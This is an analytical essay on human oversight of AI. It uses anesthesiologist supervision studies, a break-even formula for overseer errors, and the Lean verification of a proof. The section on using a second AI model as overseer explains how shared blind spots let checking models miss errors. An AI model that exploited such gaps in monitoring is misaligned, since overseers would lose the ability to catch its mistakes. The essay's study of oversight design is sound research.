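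For AI, this last problem is probably the most serious flaw in fan-out. A robot that gets stuck stops moving, so the person can see that its neglect time is over. An AI system that starts making wrong diagnoses keeps producing them at the same speed and in the same confident style. Fan-out estimates how many workers a person can keep busy, which may be far more than the number whose mistakes the person can catch.

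### When oversight adds more errors than it removes

Overseers make two kinds of mistakes. They let wrong outputs through, and they override outputs that were right. Suppose a share e of the AI's outputs is wrong. The overseer catches a share d of those errors and wrongly overrides a share f of the good outputs. For each output, oversight then removes de errors on average and adds f(1 − e) new ones. If both mistakes are equally costly, oversight helps only when de is greater than f(1 − e), which rearranges to:

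e > f/(d + f)

An overseer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of good outputs reduces the total number of errors only if the AI's error rate is above a threshold of 0.02/0.62, or 3.2%. If the AI gets 50 of 1,000 outputs wrong, the overseer catches 30 of these errors but spoils 19 of the 950 good outputs, which leaves 39 wrong instead of 50. If a better AI gets only 10 wrong, the same overseer catches 6 but spoils about 20 of the 990 good outputs. About 24 are then wrong, more than twice as many as with no overseer.

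An overseer whose skill stays the same can go from useful to harmful when the AI improves. If the AI's error rate fell to 1 in 1,000, an overseer who still caught 60% of errors would do more harm than good if they wrongly overrode more than about 6 in every 10,000 good outputs. Catching 60% would probably also be harder, because the errors that remain in a better system are likely to be the subtle ones.

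The threshold depends only on the ratio of d to f, which is a reasonable measure of an overseer's expertise. Someone who overrides at random has equal d and f, and helps only if the AI is wrong more than half the time. An overseer who catches more errors can still leave more in the final output. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, an overseer who catches 90% of errors but overrides 10% of good outputs misses 5 errors and creates 95, for a total of 100. Another who catches only 30% of errors but overrides 0.5% of good outputs ends up with about 40.

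A missed error and a wrong override often do different amounts of harm. If a missed error does k times as much harm, the threshold becomes f/(kd + f). In cancer screening, a missed tumor might be ten times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up scan. The threshold for the overseer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of correct decisions then falls from 3.2% to 0.3%, and oversight is worthwhile even for the better AI with 10 errors in 1,000. With a self-driving car, a wrong override can be the more harmful mistake. The car's usual error might be a slightly late turn, while a wrong override might mean grabbing the wheel as the car avoids a cyclist. If the override is ten times as harmful, the threshold rises to 25%. Regulators therefore need to know how much harm each mistake does, as well as the error rates, to decide whether oversight is worthwhile.

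The formula also assumes that overseers replace a wrong output with a right one. An overseer who recognizes a bad diagnosis but can't find the correct one does less good than the formula suggests, unless they can refer the patient to someone who can.

### Using a second AI as the overseer

Companies often have one AI model check another, which removes the limit on how many outputs can be checked. But the second model is unlikely to catch errors that it would make itself. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) asked many models the same legal questions and found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

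Suppose a checking model would catch 60% of a first model's errors if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. If a third of the first model's errors lie in a blind spot that both share, the checker catches only 40%, and its threshold rises from 3.2% to 4.8%. Better models may not solve this, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), using models from different families lowered the correlation between errors but did not remove the blind spot. The two models in that experiment judged the same fixed claims, and errors may be even more closely related when one model judges another's writing.

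### When checking is easier than doing

An overseer doesn't always need as much expertise as the worker. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone who can multiply can check that 89 × 97 is correct. Checking needs less skill than doing when there is a clear standard for a right answer and the checker has everything needed to apply it at the time.

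Mathematical proof now provides an extreme case. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on the proof with Claude, the company's AI. There was no paper for people to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Alpöge instead released 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. A formal proof is checked exhaustively, usually by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Lean's users certified the proof as correct the next day.

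Nobody had to follow the argument, but people still had to judge whether the computer had checked the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, shows a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert can spot the mistake in two lines of code, but someone who doesn't know Lean probably would not. Buzzard also looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code. In about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

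The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly this statement, and that dozens of people compiled the code themselves. People also had to decide whether to trust the checking software. According to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026), AI had recently helped find a number of bugs in Lean's core and in other proof checkers, so the community ran several checkers written in different programming languages, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

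Such a check catches nearly every error and rejects almost no good proofs, so by the break-even formula it is worthwhile even if the AI is almost always right. The remaining human work was small compared with finding the proof, but it still took experts, and in other cases it can be much larger. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. When Buzzard wrote, he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the most important ones.

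Most work that needs oversight is harder to check. Suppose an AI system prescribes a blood pressure drug that will slowly damage a particular patient's kidneys. The prescription looks normal, no software can prove it safe, and the harm may not show in a blood test for weeks. To catch the error, a physician has to predict what the drug will do, which takes much the same knowledge as prescribing it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites research finding that human oversight is hardest to scale for tasks that are easy to perform and hard to verify. Late feedback also makes it hard for overseers to improve. Unlike a mathematician whose proof fails to compile, a physician who approves a harmful prescription may never learn of the error, and the clinic can't calculate d or f without knowing which prescriptions were wrong.

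### Why authority multiplies skill

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognize a problem and the control to act on it. Let s be the probability that the overseer can stop a detected error in time. Oversight then prevents a share sde of outputs from going wrong, instead of de. If the overseer has no power to act, s is zero and oversight prevents no errors, however expert the overseer is.

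Take the overseer who catches 30 of 50 errors, and suppose that only half of the detected errors can be stopped. Oversight now prevents 15 errors while still creating 19, so 54 outputs are wrong instead of 50. Training the overseer to catch 80% of errors would prevent 5 more, while making every detected error stoppable would prevent 15 more. The organization should fix the authority first. (If the lack of authority blocks wrong overrides just as often as right ones, oversight still does some good, but only half as much.)

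Some systems act too fast for any person to stop. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel injector pumps, for which engineers set strict limits in advance. The same approach could work for an AI agent that makes payments if the bank caps the amount the agent can send without approval.

A high supervision ratio also reduces s, because an overseer who is busy with one worker can't stop another's mistake. Suppose each worker needs the overseer 10% of the time, as before, and an error gets through whenever any other worker needs the overseer at the same time. With N workers, the overseer is free with probability 0.9^(N−1). The table uses the same overseer, who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of good outputs, and an AI that gets 50 of 1,000 outputs wrong.

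| Workers per overseer | Chance that the overseer is free | Wrong results per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 39 |
| 2 | 90% | 42 |
| 4 | 73% | 47 |
| 6 | 59% | 51 |
| 10 | 39% | 57 |

With six or more workers, this overseer does more harm than good. A better overseer, who catches 90% of errors and wrongly overrides only 1% of good outputs, would end up with 42 wrong results while covering ten workers, the same number the weaker overseer gets with two. In practice the gap would probably be smaller, since even an expert notices less when watching ten workers.

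The ratio matters much less if the work can wait. Finished code can sit in a queue until an engineer has time to read it, so a busy overseer causes delays rather than errors, and the figure stays at 39 however many agents there are. This holds only while the engineer reads carefully. If the queue grows faster than the engineer can read it, they have to start skimming, and d falls.

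## Anesthesia outcomes under different physician supervision

American hospitals use several of these arrangements. An anesthesiologist directs the anesthetic for some patients but not others, and may be covering one operation or four at once. Researchers have compared these patients' outcomes using insurance claims and hospital records. Nobody has run a randomized trial in the United States, so the results depend heavily on how well the researchers adjusted for differences in patients' health and the operations they had.

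### With and without an anesthesiologist in charge

The best-known comparison, *Anesthesiologist direction and patient outcomes* (Silber, Kennedy and colleagues, 2000), analyzed Medicare claims for 217,440 elderly patients who had general or orthopedic surgery at 245 Pennsylvania hospitals between 1991 and 1994. It counted a case as "directed" if an anesthesiologist billed Medicare for giving the anesthetic or for medically directing a nurse anesthetist or trainee physician. The other 23,010 cases were "undirected".

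The undirected group included several kinds of cases. Silber (2000), in a policy brief also called *Anesthesiologist Direction and Patient Outcomes*, explains that 61% of them had no separate bill for anesthesia. A hospital employee or an undirected trainee may have given the anesthetic in those cases. The other 39% included cases where a physician other than an anesthesiologist directed the anesthetic and cases where a nurse anesthetist sent a bill but no physician did. In some of these, an anesthesiologist supervised but didn't meet the conditions for medical direction.

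Medicare required a physician to supervise nurse anesthetists throughout this period, so all of these patients officially had some physician supervising their anesthesia care. Silber acknowledges that the study therefore did not directly test whether nurse anesthetists need a physician's supervision. It comes closer to testing whether the supervisor needs to be an expert in anesthesia. That question is probably more useful for AI, since organizations usually put somebody in charge of a system but may not choose an expert.

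After adjustment, undirected patients had 8% higher odds of dying within 30 days of admission than directed patients. Silber and colleagues estimated that this amounted to 2.5 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Together, these figures imply that about 32 of every 1,000 directed patients died, compared with about 35 undirected patients.

Complications were equally common in both groups, with an odds ratio of 1.00. But patients who had complications had 10% higher odds of dying, which researchers call "failure to rescue," without an anesthesiologist's direction. That comes to 6.9 extra deaths per 1,000 patients with complications.

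Silber interprets the results to mean that expertise matters most once a patient has a complication. If two patients develop dangerously low blood pressure after bowel surgery, for example, the one whose physician recognizes the cause sooner is more likely to survive. Silber argues that failure to rescue depends more on caregivers' skill and training than the death rate does, and is less affected by errors in measuring how sick the patients were.

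If this is right, overseers of AI may need to be able to spot mistakes and also take over the work, as an anesthesiologist does by changing the drugs or replacing the breathing tube.

The evidence for this interpretation is weaker than it looks, because Medicare claims record complications poorly, as Silber notes. If two hospitals each have 100 patients with complications, of whom 8 die, both have a true failure-to-rescue rate of 8%. But if one hospital records only 80 of those patients' complications, including those of all 8 who died, its rate appears to be 10% even though its care was just as good.

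### Could sicker patients explain the difference?

Undirected patients were more likely to have heart failure or an irregular heartbeat and to have come in through the emergency room. They also tended to be in smaller hospitals with less specialized equipment. Their odds of death were 35% higher before statistical adjustment and 8% higher after it, so the adjustment removed about three quarters of the gap. The rest could disappear if the records omitted even a modest part of how sick these patients were.

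Lewis, Nicholson and colleagues (2014) consider this a real possibility in *Physician anaesthetists versus non-physician providers of anaesthesia for surgical patients*, a review for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of death, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, ran from 1.00 to 1.15. The study also counted an existing illness only if it appeared in a patient's claims from the three months before admission, which Lewis and colleagues thought would miss many long-standing conditions.

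Silber's team found the same result when they left out emergencies, when they left out cases with no anesthesia bill, and when they adjusted for each individual hospital. The hospital adjustment is the most convincing check, because a badly run hospital should harm its directed and undirected patients alike. But it does not rule out the possibility that a hospital's anesthesiologists tended to take the healthier patients, or that sicker patients tended to arrive at night when no anesthesiologist was there.

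The researchers' classification of patients who had several anesthetics is harder to defend. Lewis and colleagues report that such a patient counted as undirected if there was any day on which none of the anesthetics was directed. For example, a patient might deteriorate after a bowel operation directed by an anesthesiologist, then have a small follow-up procedure on a later day with an undirected anesthetic from a nurse anesthetist. If the patient died, the death would count against undirected care, even though the deterioration began under an anesthesiologist.

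A small number of such patients would matter, because an excess of 2.5 deaths per 1,000 among 23,010 undirected patients is only about 58 deaths over the four years. Silber called for researchers to confirm the results by reading medical charts, which would show who was in the room.

Silber and colleagues paid for most of the study themselves. Lewis and colleagues note that grants from a federal research agency and the American Board of Anesthesiology, which certifies anesthesiologists, had supported the underlying methods. Anesthesiologists cite the study often. In *Physician Anesthesiologist Care Decreases Risk of Death and Complications* (2021), the American Society of Anesthesiologists calls it the "gold standard" and says patients are more likely to die if a physician anesthesiologist does not provide their anesthesia. This is misleading because the directed group included patients who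 received anesthesia from a nurse anesthetist under an anesthesiologist's direction.

### A study of safer operations

Pine and colleagues tried to avoid these problems in a 2003 study, one of the six in Lewis and colleagues' review. The study covered 404,194 Medicare patients in 22 states who had one of eight common operations, such as a knee replacement or gallbladder removal. They left out emergencies and every case with a missing or unclear anesthesia bill. They then used each patient's age, diagnoses, operation and hospital to estimate how many deaths to expect.

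| Who provided the anesthesia | Patients | Expected deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anesthesiologist alone | 134,335 | 582 | 604 |
| Nurse anesthetist alone | 33,151 | 147 | 151 |
| Both, as a team | 236,708 | 823 | 796 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Hospitals where nurse anesthetists gave all the anesthesia had 61 deaths among 13,592 patients, slightly fewer than the 68 the model predicted.

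This result is compatible with the Pennsylvania study's, although the two seem to conflict. If nurse anesthetists working alone had had 8% more deaths than expected, there would have been about 158 instead of 151. Chance could easily move a count of this size by 20 in either direction, so the data could not distinguish an 8% increase from no increase.

The patients were also at much lower risk. In the hospital, 0.38% of them died, compared with a 30-day death rate of over 3% in Pennsylvania. An 8% increase on such a low rate is 0.3 deaths per 1,000 patients. If experts contribute mainly by rescuing patients in trouble, their benefit would be hardest to detect in planned operations on fairly healthy people. Pine and colleagues also counted only deaths before discharge, so they missed anyone who died after going home.

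Pine and colleagues thought the Pennsylvania figure of 2.5 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, or one in 400, was implausibly large, because estimates at the time held that anesthesia killed one patient in 200,000 to 300,000. Silber had already suggested that intensive care often keeps patients alive for days after something goes wrong in the operating room, so nobody attributes the death to anesthesia. Anesthesiologists may also help in ways that have little to do with the anesthetic, such as noticing a heart problem before surgery. Both explanations are plausible, but the gap is at least 500-fold, and unmeasured illness seems likely to explain some of it.

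The nurse anesthetists' association published the study in its own journal, and the association's foundation paid for part of it. Lewis and colleagues mistakenly recorded the study as unfunded and rated its risk of bias from funding as low.

### Why the reviewers reached no verdict

Lewis and colleagues screened 8,102 titles for the Cochrane review *Physician anaesthetists versus nurse anaesthetists for surgical patients* and found no randomized trials. The six studies they included covered more than 1.5 million patients, nearly all in the United States, and their results were inconsistent. The review concludes that "No definitive statement can be made" about which type of care is better. Complications caused directly by anesthesia are rare, and none of the studies had data good enough to rule out other explanations.

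Researchers have long struggled with case mix. In 1954, Beecher and Todd reported on almost 600,000 anesthetics at ten institutions and found substantially higher death rates when anesthesiologists gave them than when nurse anesthetists did. The two groups of patients had similar physical health scores, so they concluded that the anesthesiologists' cases must have been more complex in ways the scores did not capture. Few people would conclude from these figures that anesthesiologists are dangerous, and the same caution should apply to studies with less surprising results.

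Both professions have used Cochrane's review. The anesthesiologists' society responded with a statement titled *Nurse anesthetist care not equal to physician anesthesiologist-led care* (2014). That claim goes well beyond the review, which found no good evidence either that the two are equal or that they differ. A nurse anesthetists' association hosts a copy of the review among its material on nurse anesthetists' safety.

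Seven years later, in a Canadian review of research published up to June 2021, Banerjee and Askin found four more studies but still could not reach a definite conclusion. In one of the four, on knee and shoulder surgery, patients went somewhere other than home afterwards, such as a hospital ward, significantly more often with nurse anesthetists alone than with anesthesiologists alone. The rate was not significantly higher when nurse anesthetists worked with an anesthesiologist. This would fit with the anesthesiologist's involvement helping, although the type of patient may again have differed. Banerjee and Askin think a randomized trial is unlikely, for ethical and practical reasons.

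### The supervisor's own qualifications

Most anesthesiologists take examinations to become board certified. Silber's team also used the Pennsylvania records to see whether patients did worse when their anesthesiologist was not certified. The team focused on anesthesiologists 11 to 25 years out of medical school, which excluded recent graduates who may not have finished certification.

According to a summary by the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which helped fund the work, the researchers compared 8,894 patients of uncertified midcareer anesthesiologists with the rest of a group of nearly 145,000. The odds of death and of failure to rescue were both 13% higher with the uncertified anesthesiologists. This amounted to 3.8 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, or about 34 in total.

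Having an uncertified anesthesiologist was associated with a larger increase in deaths than having no anesthesiologist direct the case. The anesthesiologist's skill probably doesn't explain all of that difference. Uncertified anesthesiologists were more likely to work in hospitals with fewer nurses per bed, fewer certified surgeons and other signs of lower quality. Silber's team adjusted for such factors but warned that the hospitals might still explain the poor outcomes, and cautioned against using certification as the only measure of quality.

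Certification probably reflects a real difference between physicians, since certified physicians also face fewer disciplinary actions against their licenses. But a hospital that hires certified anesthesiologists probably also hires better nurses and buys better monitors, and billing records cannot fully separate these effects. A study of AI oversight that compared companies with and without expert overseers would have the same problem, because companies that pay for experts may also test their systems more carefully before anyone uses them.

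### Different workers under the same supervisors

Another approach is to keep the anesthesiologist as supervisor and change the worker. Some states allow anesthesiologist assistants as well as nurse anesthetists. Training programs for these assistants accept people with any bachelor's degree who have taken certain courses, even if they have never been nurses.

In 2018, researchers at Stanford University and the American Society of Anesthesiologists compared nurse anesthetists with anesthesiologist assistants, using data on 443,098 Medicare patients who had surgery between 2004 and 2011. Physicians supervised both groups. After adjustment, 1.7% of patients died in the hospital with nurse anesthetists and 1.6% with assistants. The difference could easily be chance, since the confidence interval ran from about three fewer deaths per 1,000 patients with assistants to one more. Hospital stays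 and medical costs were also about the same.

The researchers dealt with case mix better than most earlier studies. They compared patients within the same hospital and used day-to-day changes in the number of assistants at work. If an assistant calls in sick, that day's patients are more likely to get a nurse anesthetist, for a reason unrelated to their health. The researchers could not see the staff schedules, so they estimated staffing from the share of each day's operations that involved an assistant.

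They suggest that supervision and teamwork may make up for any differences in the workers' training. They compare this to teaching hospitals, where beginners replace experienced trainees every July. Many studies have found that patients do no worse that month.

But their study had no unsupervised group, so it cannot show that supervision affected the results. Anesthesiologist assistants and nurse anesthetists might be equally good without a physician, or one group might be much worse and the anesthesiologists were correcting for it. The results would look the same either way. A company that finds equal error rates for two AI models under human review has the same problem. To find out which model needs the reviewers more, it would have to look at how often they stepped in.

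The society paid for the study and employed one of its authors, although the Stanford researchers had the final say over the design and publication. The society had an interest in the result because assistants who must work under anesthesiologists are less of a threat to its members than nurse anesthetists who can work without them.

### When one anesthesiologist covers more operations

The strongest evidence on supervision ratios is *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022), by a team at the University of Michigan. It covers major inpatient operations, other than heart surgery, at 23 hospitals from 2010 to 2017. All the patients had an anesthesiologist, and the study compared patients by how many other operations their anesthesiologist was covering at the same time.

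Anesthesiologists sign in and out of each case, so the researchers could tell how many operations each one was covering at any minute. They averaged this number over each patient's operation. If an anesthesiologist covers two rooms for the first 90 minutes of a two-hour operation and four rooms for the last 30, the average is 2.5, which puts the patient in the group with more than two and up to three operations.

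The researchers then used each patient's health, operation and hospital to estimate how likely that patient was to end up at each level of coverage, and matched patients across the groups who had similar likelihoods. That left 578,815 patients. The outcome was death within 30 days or a serious heart, lung, digestive, urinary, bleeding or infection complication.

| Operations covered, on average | Patients | Death or serious complication | Difference per 1,000 patients |
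|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48,555 | About 4.8% (implied) | 2 or 3 fewer |
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% | Comparison group |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% | 1.9 more |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% | 6.9 more |

The 4.8% for patients whose anesthesiologist had no other operation is calculated from the other figures. The University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* gives an overall rate of 5.19%, and the single-operation group must have had a rate of about 4.8% to produce this average, assuming that all the percentages were calculated in the same way. The anesthesiologists in this group were still supervising, since the study excluded operations where they gave the anesthetic personally, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Increasing anesthesiologist coverage responsibilities associated with increased surgical patient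 mortality*. The group is also probably the least typical, because a hospital that assigns an anesthesiologist to only one nurse anesthetist may be worried about the patient.

Compared with the group with one to two operations, the odds ratio was 1.04 for the group with two to three and 1.15 for the group with three to four, both statistically significant. Risk rose faster at the top of the range, as expected if the harm comes from two patients needing the anesthesiologist at once, but the estimates are too uncertain to confirm that pattern.

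A patient's risk is about 1 in 145 higher in the last row of the table than in the second. Across the 67,010 patients in the last row, that increase would come to about 460 people. All of these patients had an anesthesiologist who was within Medicare's limit of four overlapping cases, so the ratio can still matter when the limit is met.

### Is the ratio really the cause?

The true effect may be larger than 6.9 per 1,000, because hospitals do not assign ratios at random. Sachin Kheterpal, an anesthesiologist on the Michigan team, told the university that anesthesiologists have long thought one person should cover four rooms only when it seems safe. If hospitals follow this principle, patients in the top group should be healthier than average, and any illness that the records missed would make a high ratio look safer than it is.

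The bias could also make high ratios look more harmful than they are. An anesthesiologist may be covering four rooms because two colleagues are out sick or several emergencies have arrived, and on such a day the surgeons and ward nurses are probably stretched too. Matching patients by hospital does not remove this problem, because staffing and workload vary from day to day within a hospital. Researchers could test for it by checking whether patients also do worse on busy days when each anesthesiologist covers few rooms.

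The outcome is also hard to interpret because it combines deaths with complications as different as pneumonia and urinary problems, and an anesthesiologist has more influence over some of these than others. The result therefore does not mean seven more deaths per 1,000 operations. The data on complications also come from the diagnosis codes that hospitals enter at discharge, which Lewis and colleagues considered unreliable in the earlier research.

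Averaging the ratio over the whole operation may hide when the danger occurs. Two patients could have the same average, but one whose anesthesiologist covers four rooms during induction could be at much greater risk than one whose anesthesiologist covers four rooms during a quiet hour in the middle. Epstein and Dexter's records, in which demand for anesthesiologists peaked before 8 a.m., suggest that this timing matters. If it does, a hospital might prevent some of the harm by staggering its first operations, without hiring anyone.

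Hiring more anesthesiologists would be expensive. Suppose 1,000 operations last three hours each. Covering them takes 750 hours of anesthesiologists' time at 1:4 and 1,500 at 1:2. If the ratio caused the whole difference of 6.9 deaths or serious complications per 1,000 operations, the hospital would need about 110 extra hours to prevent each one. Many hospitals would consider that worthwhile for major surgery, but it is a poor use of anesthesiologists if another hospital has none. If the ratio caused only a fifth of the difference, preventing each death or complication would take five times as many hours.

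The National Institutes of Health helped fund the study. Nurse anesthetists can point out that it included no patients who had a nurse anesthetist without an anesthesiologist, so it provides no evidence that such patients do worse. Anesthesiologists can use it to argue for closer supervision, but it also suggests that some anesthesiologists cover more rooms than is best for patients. The University of Michigan says its own hospitals rarely use a ratio of 1:4.

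### Other evidence on divided attention

Surgeons also divide their attention when one of their operations overlaps with another. The Harvard Gazette's *With two major exceptions, overlapping surgeries are safe overall* (2019) describes a study of more than 60,000 operations, some of them overlapping. Overlap did not lead to more deaths or complications overall, but patients at high risk because of their age or health and patients having coronary bypass surgery did worse when their operations overlapped with others.

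The Michigan result may likewise be an average of a very small effect on most patients and a large one on a few. If so, a hospital could keep most of the savings from a high ratio by assigning its sickest patients to anesthesiologists who cover fewer rooms. An organization that oversees AI could do the same if it can tell in advance which cases are risky. For instance, it could have one person oversee many agents that draft routine emails and assign a dedicated engineer to an agent that changes a payment system.

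Nobody seems to have repeated the Michigan analysis at other hospitals. The nearest later study, *The impact of an anesthesia residency teaching service on anesthesia-controlled time* (Lynch, Mongan and Hoefnagel, 2024), compared outcomes for 15,084 planned operations at one health system in Florida. An anesthesiologist worked alone in 939 operations. In the others, an anesthesiologist supervised either trainees at a ratio of 1:2 or nurse anesthetists and anesthesiologist assistants at 1:2 or 1:3. The study found no clinically significant differences in deaths within 30 days or in heart, lung and kidney complications.

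This is mildly reassuring about supervision at low ratios, especially because the supervised patients were sicker. But Lynch and colleagues did not separate 1:2 from 1:3 and had no cases at 1:4, where the Michigan team found most of the increase. Their study was also far too small to detect a difference of that size. A study would need roughly 17,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5.06% to 5.75%.

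Studies of AI oversight will also need large samples. Even if serious errors are as common as complications after major surgery, a clinic may need tens of thousands of consultations to learn whether its physicians should each oversee two AI systems or four. If errors are ten times rarer, the clinic would need about ten times as many consultations to detect the same relative increase.

### Scoring how well anesthesiologists supervise

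All of these studies measure either whether a physician supervised the anesthesia or how many rooms each supervisor covered at once. None measures how well the physician supervised. An anesthesiologist who covers four rooms and arrives at every induction on time may supervise better than one who covers two but spends the morning in the office.

*Patient and Operational Factors Do Not Substantively Affect the Annual Departmental Quality* (Dexter, Hindman and colleagues, 2024) describes how the University of Iowa measures the quality of anesthesiologists' supervision. Each day, the hospital asks trainees by email to rate the anesthesiologists who supervised them the day before. The form has nine items, each scored from 1 ("never") to 4 ("always"). They include whether the anesthesiologist came promptly when there was a problem, was present at critical moments such as induction, and discussed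 the plan before the anesthetic. Most ratings take less than a minute. Anesthesiologists see only summaries, every six months, so trainees can be fairly candid.

Dexter, who also worked on the study of 24 operating rooms in Philadelphia, tested whether the supervision scores mostly reflect easy days. If trainees gave better ratings when their patients were healthy, a link between good supervision and good outcomes would mean little. Dexter and colleagues compared 40,718 ratings from eight years with the patients' ages and health, the types of operation and the time of day. None made a meaningful difference. The number of orthopedic operations in a day had a statistically significant effect, but changed the share of perfect scores by only 0.8 percentage points.

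Researchers could therefore compare the patients of highly rated and poorly rated supervisors with little risk that the better supervisors had easier cases, a problem that has affected this research since the 1950s. But several of the scored items are about teaching and respect, which may do little for the patient. The ratings also come from trainees, who may value different things from an experienced nurse anesthetist and cannot report a danger that neither they nor the supervisor noticed.

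A similar form would be easy to make for people who oversee AI. An AI agent cannot say whether its overseer treated it with respect, but its logs can show how long it waited for an answer and whether the overseer opened the file before approving it. A company would still have to check that overseers with good scores prevent more harm. Nobody has yet shown this for anesthesiologists. Dexter and colleagues note that researchers have not established a direct link between patients' outcomes and skills such as teamwork, partly because finding one would require so many patients.

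## What happened when supervision requirements were dropped

State opt-outs from Medicare's supervision rule are a natural experiment, because researchers can compare the same states before and after the requirement ended.

### Fourteen states before and after opting out

*No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision By Physicians* (Dulisse and Cromwell, 2010) used a 5% sample of Medicare patients to study 481,440 hospital stays for surgery between 1999 and 2005. Fourteen mostly rural states opted out of the supervision requirement during this period. They had 68,744 of the stays, 41,868 before they opted out and 26,876 afterwards.

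The study used billing codes to sort the stays by who provided anesthesia: an anesthesiologist alone, a nurse anesthetist without an anesthesiologist, or a team of both. It looked at whether the patient died in the hospital or had any of seven complications, such as respiratory failure or a collapsed lung.

The table gives the odds ratios for the states that opted out. Each ratio compares patients in those states with patients of anesthesiologists working alone in the other states, adjusted for year, procedure complexity, and the patient's age, sex and race.

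| Who gave the anesthesia | Death, before opt-out | Death, after | Complications, before | Complications, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse anesthetist alone | 0.651 | 0.689 | 0.798 | 0.813 |
| Anesthesiologist alone | 0.797 | 0.788 | 0.824 | 0.818 |
| Team | 0.708 | 0.565 | 0.927 | 0.903 |

When a nurse anesthetist worked alone, the odds of death were 35% lower than the comparison group's before the opt-out and 31% lower afterwards. Dulisse and Cromwell found no statistically significant change in deaths and recommended that Medicare drop the supervision requirement in every state.

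The ratios were just as low while the supervision rule was in force, so they are not evidence that ending supervision makes surgery safer. Differences in how hard the cases were are a more likely explanation. Patients did better in these states even when an anesthesiologist worked alone, and Dulisse and Cromwell suggest this may be because rural hospitals send their hardest cases to big cities. Within these states, patients of nurse anesthetists working alone were also less likely to die than patients of anesthesiologists working alone. Less training is unlikely to save lives, so the nurse anesthetists probably had easier cases.

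Dulisse and Cromwell found that anesthesiologists working alone handled more complex procedures than nurse anesthetists working alone. They measured complexity with Medicare's base units, which are 3 for a thyroid biopsy and 8 for a cardiac catheterization. In the opt-out states in 2005, the average was 8.3 for anesthesiologists alone and 7.2 for nurse anesthetists alone. Each extra unit was associated with a 7% higher risk of death. The statistical model adjusted for base units, but these describe only the procedure. A hip replacement has the same number of units whether or not the patient has heart failure. Dulisse and Cromwell accept that base units may miss some complexity, but believe that better measures would not change their results.

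The before-and-after comparison is more useful because any lasting difference between the states cancels out. After the opt-outs, the odds of death rose by 6% with nurse anesthetists alone and fell by 1% with anesthesiologists alone, but both changes could easily be due to chance.

An increase in deaths could also have gone unnoticed. The published shares and death rates imply that about 6,000 patients had a nurse anesthetist alone after their state opted out, and that about 130 of them died. If the opt-outs had raised deaths by 8%, the difference that Silber and colleagues estimated in Pennsylvania, only about 10 more patients would have died, too few to distinguish from chance. Chance also makes the yearly death rates vary widely. In the opt-out states, the rate with anesthesiologists alone fell from 3.82% in 2004 to 1.32% in 2005, and better care is unlikely to cut deaths by two thirds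 in a year.

The odds of death changed most for the teams' patients, falling by a fifth. Patients of nurse anesthetists working alone therefore went from 8% lower odds of death than the teams' patients to 22% higher. An opponent of the opt-outs could cite this as evidence of harm, but it may also be due to chance or to hospitals changing which patients they gave to teams.

### Did the opt-outs change who was in the room?

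Dulisse and Cromwell point out that an opt-out can affect patients only if hospitals change who gives the anesthesia and if that choice matters to patients.

Hospitals may not have changed much when states opted out of the supervision requirement. Between 1999 and 2005, the share of operations with a nurse anesthetist alone rose from 17.6% to 22.5% in the states that opted out, and from 7.0% to 12.0% in the others. Both increases were about five percentage points, so something other than the opt-outs probably caused most of the growth.

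One notable difference was that the share of operations with a team fell from 41.7% to 34.7% in the opt-out states and hardly changed elsewhere. The opt-outs may have replaced some teams with nurse anesthetists working alone, but they probably don't explain most of the fall, because more than half of it came by 2001 and the first state opted out only in December of that year.

Research on access to surgery also suggests that the opt-outs changed little. *Assessing the impact of state “opt-out” policy on access* (Schneider, Ohsfeldt and colleagues, 2017) found no significant change in the number of inpatient operations after states opted out. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Outcomes Research* (2021) lists three more studies with similar results. In one, Medicare patients in opt-out states traveled as far for common operations as patients elsewhere.

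The society paid for two of these four studies, including Schneider's, and presents them as evidence that opt-outs don't benefit patients. It also argues that removing physician supervision "jeopardizes patients' lives." These arguments are hard to reconcile, because a law that barely changes who gives anesthesia is unlikely to endanger many patients.

Even where the opt-outs did change something, the official supervisor could have been the surgeon rather than an expert in anesthesia. Dulisse and Cromwell note that surgeons largely defer to whoever gives the anesthesia. The study therefore mostly tests what happens when someone with little expertise in the work stops being officially responsible for it, so it is unsurprising that patients did about as well as before.

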